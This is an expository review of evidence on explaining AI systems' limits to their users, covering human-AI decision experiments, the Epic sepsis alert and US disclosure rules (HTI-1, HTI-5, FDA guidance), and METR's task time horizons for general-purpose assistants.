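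The AI was a mock-up whose accuracy the researchers had fixed in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items of one difficult type and one of five of another. The difficult reviews were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks, and the difficult birds were two species of wren and two of woodpecker. On these ten items, the third group of participants saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone who had the AI was told it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

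People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The gain was about 14 percentage points for reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 for birds (0 to 16). The difference for satellite images was not significant, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time and had little to gain from a weaker AI.

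Radiologists at a hospital that has already bought a tool will see its output in any case, so the hospital needs a different comparison, between people with the AI and the descriptions and people with the AI alone. Adding the descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The groups had at most 25 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it supports behaviour descriptions less strongly than later summaries suggest. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) credit the descriptions with improvements in all three domains in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people rely on AI advice.

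The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone, because they trusted its wrong labels. People who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. They could already tell the two species apart, and the description gave them a reason to check for themselves.

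The descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on either difficult group of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the other ten would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). On average, participants with the descriptions scored below the AI's 73%.

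They had the information they needed but would have had to work out how to use it. A line such as "the AI is usually wrong here, so consider the opposite answer" might have helped more. Pathologists in the prostate project rated similar advice most useful, which told them when to consider the system's suggestion. Cabrera and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test descriptions that suggest an alternative answer.

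The accuracy of people with descriptions rose by about 0.6 points per item on reviews and 0.3 on birds, while the other groups showed no significant improvement. In the bird task, people with descriptions were more accurate from the start than those with the AI alone. This suggests that descriptions can save people some learning by trial and error, though this analysis was not planned in advance.

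The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. The woodpecker result therefore shows that people's decisions can improve without a significant change in the trust they report.

### The danger of an incomplete list

Cabrera and colleagues had expected the benefit to come from people correcting the AI's known errors. They concluded that part of it came from the other 20 items, where people with descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more. On the ordinary reviews, people with descriptions beat those working alone by about 20 points, and people with the AI but no descriptions beat them by about 13. The study reports no significant difference between the two groups that had the AI, so the finding of extra reliance is tentative. But it makes sense, because a system whose errors seem confined to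 a few recognisable groups looks more dependable elsewhere.

In the experiment, people were right to follow the AI more on those items, because it was 95% accurate on them. The researchers could describe every cluster of errors because they had designed them, but a provider has to find its system's weaknesses by testing and will probably miss some.

Suppose that five of the 20 ordinary items had belonged to a third difficult group that nobody had discovered, and that the AI was right on only one of those five and on 14 of the other 15. Someone who accepted every output that came without a description would get 15 of the 20 right while expecting to get 19. If they had been given no descriptions at all, they might have stayed more alert and caught some of the errors.

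The warning that the invented hospital shows on blurred scans carries the same risk. A radiologist who gets used to it may start to assume that somebody has cleared any scan without a warning. If the detector also misses bleeds in the ventricles and nobody has noticed, the blur warning could make her more likely to miss them too. The introduction should therefore tell her that the absence of a warning means only that the hospital knows of no particular problem with scans of that kind. The hospital should also regularly check some scans without warnings, since a new weakness would show up there.

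### Lessons about when to follow the AI

Mozannar and colleagues tried to automate the search for cases where people should change how they use an AI. In their main task, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The researchers first had 25 people do this with and without an AI's help, so they knew for each photograph whether the AI was right, whether people were right on their own, and whether people tended to take the AI's answer.

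Their program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar photographs have similar lists. It adds the AI's answer and searches for regions, which are groups of neighbouring cases. A region has to be neither too small nor too large, and in most of its cases the same choice (using the AI's answer or ignoring it) has to be the better one. The program also requires a minimum gain over what people already do:

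gain = errors people make with their usual habits − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of empty motorways at night. The AI is right on 90 of them, but people often ignore it and are right on only 75. A rule to use the AI's answer here would add 15 correct answers. If people already followed the AI on these photographs, the rule would add none and the program would leave it out. So people learn only the rules that would improve their decisions.

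A language model then describes each region. It receives captions for 15 photographs inside the region and five outside it, and writes a description that separates the two sets. The program looks for photographs outside the region that match the description and photographs inside that don't. It adds these to the examples, and the language model tries again. In one case, the first description was of a motorway at night in various kinds of weather. It left out that the road was empty, because cars appear in captions only when there are some in the photograph. The program found a photograph of a busy city street at night that resembled the description, and the language model then added that the motorway was clear of traffic.

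All participants in the main experiment saw a card about the AI before they started. It gave the AI's accuracy as 78% and the average person's as 72%, described the training photographs (from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area), and listed the AI's accuracy for several kinds of scene. For instance, the AI was right only 62% of the time when there were one to four traffic lights, compared with 86% when there were none. Participants couldn't sort photographs this way in advance, because their task was to find out whether there was a light. But they could infer from the two figures that the AI overlooked many lights, so its answer "no light" deserved some suspicion.

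Some participants also took ten lessons, one for each region. In each lesson, they judged a photograph from the region, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the region's description, the recommended choice, and how well people and the AI did there. They could also view more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs. People with the AI and the card, but no lessons, were right 77.2% of the time, while those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time. This gain of 5.4 points (5.2% in the paper's summary) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). The AI alone scored 79.0% and people alone 78.5%. The lessons also cut the time people took per photograph from 7.8 seconds to 5.9.

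Everyone in the experiment saw the card, so it measured what the lessons added to a written summary, but not the effect of the summary itself. It also can't show which part of the lessons worked. Another group practised with feedback but no descriptions, on examples from regions found by a different method, and scored 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was only 2.2 points below the full lessons, a gap that could be due to chance. Descriptions may still matter. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's strong and weak regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

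Mozannar and colleagues also showed the advice beside each output. When a photograph fell into one of the regions, participants saw the region's description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer. People who had taken the lessons did no better with these recommendations (79.9%) and took longer to decide.

In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The lessons had no effect. People with the AI and the card scored 75.0%, and those who had also taken the lessons scored 74.4%. People who had only the recommendations scored 69.8% and took about six seconds longer per question. That drop of about five points is not conclusive (adjusted p = 0.10), but it is a reason to test such recommendations before giving them to users.

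The lessons had less room to help on the exam questions, because people alone scored 52.8% and the AI scored 72.9%, so taking the AI's answer was usually the best choice. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and sometimes wrote that it couldn't answer the question. Mozannar and colleagues think these messages already helped people see when to try harder themselves.

### Warnings and uncertainty cues from chatbots

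People rarely get a lesson before they ask a chatbot for advice. Bo and colleagues compared three measures simpler than a lesson in a randomised experiment with 400 online workers. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy.

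One group saw the advice alone. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument or calculation that they had to finish themselves to reach the answer.

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and only on the LSAT questions, where people who saw it adopted more of the good advice and less of the bad. Highlighting and unfinished answers made people on the LSAT task more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was bad, but they also tended to adopt less of the good advice, though not significantly. On the jar task, none of the three helped people tell good advice from bad. Unfinished answers took people considerably longer to process.

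The reminder's good result is surprising, since the reminder didn't indicate where the advice was likely to be wrong. The small print under a chatbot may not work as well. Participants saw the reminder on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. The researchers also deliberately made half of the LSAT advice wrong. As in the radiologist's case, extra suspicion does much less harm under those conditions than it would with a system that is usually right. Even then, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the plain advice and any of the other versions.

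Participants could have used the AI's advice much better. They got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have got about 50% if they had always adopted it, and 62.1% if they had always known whether to adopt it. In some conditions, people also became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had used the advice.

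Highlighting uncertain words shows why users may need an explanation of what an uncertainty cue means. A language model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, even if the fact is not in doubt. It can also give a high probability to a false statement. Participants learned that red words were uncertain but not how the model's uncertainty was calculated, so they had little chance of telling a doubtful fact from an unusual choice of words.

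Blanchard and colleagues place these results in a wider literature. They separate three things that many studies don't distinguish: whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they end up relying on it. Most studies measure only reliance, so when a warning fails, we often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check anything, or checked and missed the error.

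General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in the review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and some saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The warning did not change how they responded to its advice. Another study tried to discredit AI as a source of information before people read false claims generated by AI. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced their reasoning just as much.

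More specific cues worked better. In one experiment, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas links to sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In other experiments, people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when a language model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy. Both kinds of cue vary from answer to answer, so they can help people decide which answers to check.

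### A limitation that people couldn't see

A disclosure can be specific about the technology and still be useless for telling which outputs to trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited a representative sample of 418 UK adults and showed each person 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), a score for how reliable the AI was on images of that kind, and a map of the areas of the image that had influenced the AI most. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

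Before they began, the groups received different information. One group saw no examples. Others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with several measures of how well the AI had performed. The group that learned about the AI's weakness differed significantly from the group with no examples in three of six analyses of case-by-case trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, no difference remained once the researchers allowed for participants' prior attitudes. People's ratings also showed no sign of getting closer to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because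 they never learned the correct diagnoses.

The effect may have been weak partly because the limitation disclosed was hardly actionable, one of the selection tests described earlier. Participants saw one finished photograph at a time and couldn't find out whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. They could lower their trust in all the predictions, but they couldn't tell which ones deserved less. A warning that the AI did worse on one visible type of lesion would have been a fairer test of whether disclosure helps.

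Participants each saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the information they received beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with actual cases matters more than what people learn in advance.

That may be true, but some of the difference probably comes from how they measured it. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 out of 100, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 90% would be 20 points off. The set would explain much of the difference in calibration even though nobody had noticed anything about the cases. For the trust ratings alone, before they were compared with the AI's performance, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% for the cases and 5.4%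 for the information.

The study measured participants' trust, but they never had to accept or override a prediction. Cabrera and colleagues' experiment showed that stated trust and decisions don't always change together, so this study is weak evidence about whether disclosure would help a doctor or a patient act correctly on an AI assessment.

### Professional overseers

Most of these participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks. Professionals know more about the task, which should help them find errors, but they may still not know where an AI is weak. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group as evidence that even experts can struggle to recognise which tasks an AI does badly. The training in that experiment covered how to write prompts rather than where the system fails.

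In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI judge, and the researchers planted errors in some of the AI's ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off.

Those rates are better than chance, but they would achieve little in the radiologist's case. If she overrode 44% of the 20 wrong outputs and 10% of the 80 right ones, she would end up with about 81 correct answers, the same as with no explanation. These figures measure how well experts spot errors, but not how much explaining the AI's limits would help them. For her to reach 86 correct answers without overriding any more right outputs, the explanation would have to help her catch 14 of the 20 errors instead of about nine.

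The experts in *EduPanel* also rarely changed their own ratings, revising 17% of them when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. These low rates aren't a failure in themselves, since it makes sense to keep a rating that was already correct. But the rates are so close that noticing an error seems to have had little influence on whether the experts changed their minds. An explanation that helps an overseer spot errors may therefore not be enough to change her final decision.

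### Which disclosures help, and on which tasks

Descriptions of specific weaknesses have the best record, but their benefit depends on how well people can judge a case without the AI. In the bird task, people could tell the woodpeckers apart when they looked carefully. In the review task, people working alone were right only 56% of the time, so those who doubted the AI often had little more than a guess to fall back on. A description should therefore help a radiologist who can find a bleed on a blurred scan more than a junior doctor who can't. The junior doctor also needs an instruction, such as whom to call.

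The benefit also depends on the task. The lessons helped with traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so choosing between them case by case could improve results. The lessons made no difference on exam questions, where the AI was 20 points better, and descriptions made no overall difference on satellite images, where people were well ahead of the AI. If one side is much better on nearly every case, a person who always follows that side already does well, and information about exceptions can add only a little.

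General warnings work best, if they work at all, for people who are new to a system that is often wrong. The one clear success came from a short session in which half the advice was wrong. A hospital's bleed detector is right far more than half the time, and its radiologists would see the same warning thousands of times.

When people in these trials already had an AI's help, the largest well-supported gain from explaining the AI to them was 5.4 points, for traffic lights, or about one more correct answer in every 19 photographs. Radiologists might gain more because they are better able to correct an error once they suspect it. They might also gain less because, as Cabrera and colleagues note, experts may already notice more of the AI's failures on their own and pay less attention to descriptions of them.

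## Have the explanations required in health care been read and used?

Most clinicians apparently haven't opened the required explanations, although the evidence comes mainly from the companies that had to supply them. In the trials described in the last section, researchers put the explanation in front of every participant, which nobody does in a hospital. US health care is therefore a useful test of what happens when the law makes developers (roughly the EU's "providers") supply explanations but lets hospitals decide whether anyone sees them.

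An explanation can fail in health care because the information is missing, does not reach the clinician, or describes patients unlike the clinician's own. A widely used sepsis alert shows how each of these failures affects the way staff interpret an output.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records software company Epic Systems, repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis using data from the medical record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using the model.

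Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. They also counted what would happen if a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The other cells of this table follow from their figures by subtraction.

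| | Alert | No alert | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases. Before looking at the score, a nurse would put the chance of sepsis at about 7%. An alert raises that to 12%, the share of alerts that were correct, so it is a weak reason to look at the patient again. The absence of an alert lowers the chance to 5%, which is almost no reason to relax.

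She could not have worked this out from the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds and doesn't reflect how common sepsis is at her hospital. Two sentences beside the score would have helped her more:

> In our test, 1 alert in 8 was for a patient with sepsis, and two-thirds of patients with sepsis had no alert. If you suspect sepsis, act on your own judgement even if the score is low.

Some of the correct alerts also gave staff little new information. Only 183 of the correct alerts, about 1 in 38 of all alerts, were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

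A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests one reason. It found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 using only those from before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect a serious infection. The score seems to have reflected the doctors' own suspicions through their orders. A doctor who orders a culture, sees the score rise and takes this as a second opinion is counting her own suspicion twice, and she would have known this from a line about the model's inputs.

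All three failures occurred in this case. Information was missing, because the model had spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone published a thorough independent test. Epic gave what it knew to its customers, so a nurse would have learned it only if her hospital had passed it on. Epic had developed the model on patients from three other health systems, so even a nurse who knew the stated AUC would have expected the model to perform better in Michigan than it did.

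It is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from differences between patients. Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before it deploys the model. Epic and the researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently, so they were partly measuring different things.

A weak alert can still be useful if it is somebody's job to respond to it. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists could see the warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they could not.

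In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures describe an old version, so a hospital that showed them beside today's scores would misinform its staff.

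### What the HTI-1 rule made developers disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US government agency, certifies medical-record software. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, so a condition of certification affects nearly every US hospital. ONC finalised the rule in late 2023, and developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

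The rule required developers of predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, to make 31 facts about each tool, called source attributes, available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical AI blog, summarises them. They include the tool's maker and funder, its purpose, the patients it suits, its training data, how the developer validated it, its performance, its known risks and limits, and the plans for maintenance and monitoring. Most of the ten items recommended earlier in "What should the explanation contain, and when should each part be given?" are among the 31.

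Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as a structured process for finding and reducing potential harms over a tool's lifetime, in areas such as validity, fairness, safety and privacy. It says the two duties together were the closest the United States had come to requiring model cards.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the rule applied to any predictive tool that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, including tools made by another company. The law firm Hooper Lundy points out that the rule did not cover tools that a hospital built or added for itself. A doctor could therefore see two risk scores on the same screen and have the 31 required facts about only one of them.

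For the tools it did cover, HTI-1 did more about missing information than about the other two failures. Even so, a developer could mark some attributes as unavailable, including the results of tests on data from outside the source of its training data, the kind of test that produced the Michigan figures. A developer that had never run such a test could comply by saying so, and readers would at least learn that it had not been done.

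The rule did less to get the information to clinicians. Users had to have access to a plain-language description, but developers could choose how to provide it. *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), a fact sheet from the health technology association HIMSS, lists the options as direct display, drilling down through the software, or a link. A developer could therefore put the attributes several clicks away from the alert. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" That is reasonable advice, but a nurse on a night shift is unlikely to contact a software company.

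HTI-1 let each hospital decide whether to test how well a tool worked on its own patients. The rule required the software to let selected staff edit the source attributes, so a hospital could have added its own test results, such as the share of alerts that were right on its wards.

### Why the government withdrew the requirement

On 29 December 2025, almost a year after the compliance deadline, ONC published a proposal, known as HTI-5, to remove the requirement (Federal Register, 2025). According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC proposed this because the requirement had not been shown to be clinically useful and because removing it is consistent with the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

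The proposal received more than 6,400 comments, most of them about other parts of record software. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026) argued that model cards reveal whether a system could reach biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by showing which patients its training data represented. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the requirement. Some argued that the real readers of the required explanations were the hospital teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety.

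ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It is milder than the proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that it removes all the source attributes and the risk-management duty. Both end on 28 December 2026, just under two years after they began.

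The main evidence that clinicians did not use the explanations is second-hand. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC based its reasoning on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. Developers pay to comply with the requirement, so they have an interest in its removal. They also decide how many clicks it takes to reach the information, so low use may be partly due to their designs.

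Still, the report is plausible. A list of 31 attributes is a lot to read between patients, and pathologists who read onboarding slides before a study often didn't mention the most useful advice afterwards. But low use at the bedside is a poor measure of the information's value. A doctor who learned during onboarding that a sepsis alert is right one time in eight doesn't need to look it up again every shift.

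Counting individual readers can also understate the attributes' effect, because a few readers may make decisions for the whole hospital. Suppose a hospital has 995 clinicians who never open a sepsis tool's attributes and a five-person AI committee that does. Only 0.5% of these staff read them, but if the committee finds that nobody has tested the tool outside its training sites, runs a test and raises the alert threshold, it changes what every clinician sees. To measure use properly, ONC would have needed to find out how often the attributes led a hospital to reject a tool, adjust it or train its staff differently.

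Cost was another reason for the change. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports projected net savings of $108.1 million a year, which ONC converts into a present value of $1.55 billion. These savings come from the whole rule, so they don't show what the explanations cost. Legal 500 notes that ONC expects developers to invest the savings and doesn't assume that hospitals will pay less.

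Nonalgorithmic reports a third reason, that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many of the decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule places duties on hospitals, which will now have to meet them without guaranteed information from developers. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician commenters similarly objected that without standard disclosures, they have to vet AI themselves. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but hasn't committed to any new disclosure.

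| What can go wrong | What HTI-1 did about it | What a hospital has to do from 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | Required 31 facts, some of which developers could mark as unavailable | Demand the facts in its contract |
| The information doesn't reach the clinician | Required access for users, through a link if the developer preferred | Choose the few facts staff need and show them |
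| The information doesn't fit local patients | Let selected staff edit the attributes | Test the tool on its own patients and record the results |

The steps in the right-hand column were already good practice under HTI-1, and a hospital that followed them all will lose little. A small hospital without an AI committee will lose more, because it has less bargaining power and fewer people to notice what a developer has left out.

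### What the FDA asks of device labels

The hospital's bleed detector falls under different rules because software that analyses medical images is a medical device under US law. Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Whether the FDA regulates a product can therefore depend partly on its explanation.

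The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that developers state in the labelling that the device uses AI and explain how the AI serves the intended use. They should also describe the device's inputs and outputs, how they tested it, its performance, including in relevant subgroups, and its known limitations. The draft suggests a model card as one way to present this. It also discusses testing whether users can find and understand the information, a step HTI-1 never required.

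FDA guidance consists of non-binding recommendations, and the January 2025 draft is only a proposal. Manufacturers should check whether the FDA has issued a final version before relying on the draft's wording.

The public record on devices already on sale has large gaps. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the FDA's summaries for 903 devices. Of these summaries, 505 (56%) reported a clinical performance study and 218 stated that there was none. Among the 505, only 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points, such as the size of the training data and the accuracy figures. The average score was 3.3, and about half the summaries contained no performance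 metric.

These studies measured public summaries, and a hospital that buys a device may receive fuller documents. But the public summary may be all a hospital has when it compares products before buying. Brainomix's summary is much better than average and gives sensitivity, specificity, exclusions and results by make of scanner, so the format doesn't make the gaps unavoidable. Neither study examined who read the documents in hospitals.

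### What a hospital can find out for itself

Many hospitals were already testing their tools before HTI-1 took effect. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked it for bias. A large minority therefore relied on accuracy figures from elsewhere, as a Michigan nurse would have if she had known only Epic's.

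Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements, ask for them again with every model update, and record how often staff override or reverse the tool. To show what such records can reveal, it cites a pilot in which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Someone who knows this will read the file when an approval is missing, rather than assume that the request is weak.

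Many hospitals could run a basic test of a sepsis alert by reviewing 200 alerts and counting how many of the patients had sepsis. If 24 did, the estimated share of correct alerts is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. That is precise enough for the hospital to tell nurses that most alerts are false.

Finding the missed cases takes more work because staff have to read the charts of patients who never triggered an alert. At Michigan's rates, they would need to review about 370 such charts to find 20 missed cases.

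## How can the limits of general-purpose assistants and agents be explained?

A hospital can count how often a sepsis alert is right because every alert means the same thing. No single error rate can cover a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, because people use it for tasks as different as summarising contracts, writing code and planning holidays. An explanation of its limits therefore has to be about a particular use, and the deployer usually has to write it.

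A clerk at a property company might use an assistant to summarise leases and draft letters to tenants. She might also oversee an agent, built on the same model, that reads and pays suppliers' invoices.

### What goes missing without a single purpose

The stated purpose of a general-purpose assistant, such as "helping with office work", gives a clerk almost no information about a lease summary it produces, whereas a radiologist can learn from a bleed detector's purpose what a flag is evidence for. The provider's terms of use list the uses it forbids, not the tasks the model does badly. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model makers to give information to companies that build on their models, but that information need not include test results.

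A general-purpose assistant also has no fixed test population. Brainomix could test its software on 341 head scans because its customers would also use it on head scans, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask an assistant. The clerk's company can, however, draw a random sample of its own leases. If the assistant finds the correct break date (when the tenant may leave early) in 48 of 50, its true success rate on such leases is probably between 86% and 99.5%. That result would help the clerk more than any public benchmark, but it doesn't measure how well the assistant handles rent reviews in the same leases.

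She is likely to overlook this, because people readily generalise from a few good answers. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the versatility of language models can create an "illusion of universal competence". These models also present invented facts in the same fluent, confident style as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. Unlike a blurred scan, which a radiologist can recognise, a wrong summary may look just like a right one, so the clerk's explanation has to name the tasks that go wrong.

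The provider may change the model behind the product without changing the product's name or screen, and the result of 48 out of 50 may no longer hold after such an update. The company should therefore keep those 50 leases and test the product on them again after each update.

The company also changes the system itself. If it connects the assistant to its lease database, the assistant can look up a break date instead of extracting it from a badly scanned page. If it tells the assistant to answer in one sentence, the answers may leave out caveats. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. Neither could write a full explanation alone, because the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

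### A capability figure and its conditions

Providers and evaluators publish general figures, and the best known is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and AI agents are typically several times faster. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

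The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both figures for that model. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Someone who heard only the first might hand the model a four-hour job and expect to get it back finished. The two points determine the whole curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so we can work out what it predicts for other tasks:

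| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which is why the two horizons are so far apart. The model might well finish an eight-hour task but fail a five-minute one. Extending the curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure should not be taken literally. METR (2026) explains in a January post that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

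The published figures are uncertain as well. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Opus 4.5, changes of that size would put the 50% horizon at about 3 hours 8 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 54 minutes. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. They changed when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and METR (2026) attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

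A 50% success rate can also mean either that the model has an even chance on every task or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. METR describes something in between for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

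This matters to a user deciding whether to try again. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. If it has failed a task twice, there is an 80% chance that it always fails that task, so a third attempt has only a 10% chance of success. If it succeeded half the time on every task, a third attempt would still have a 50% chance.

The figures apply mostly to self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. METR estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce 4 hours 49 minutes to about three to seven minutes. Even within software, a task's length is an imperfect guide to whether a model will succeed. METR notes that in OpenAI's tests on paid freelance jobs, the price of a job didn't predict a model's success, although price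 should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

A programmer at the property company could use a version like this:

> On self-contained programming tasks with a clear test of success, Claude Opus 4.5 should get about 4 in 5 right if an expert would need half an hour, and about half right if an expert would need five hours. It's best to run the tests on everything it returns. If it fails the same task twice, it's better to split the task up or do it yourself.

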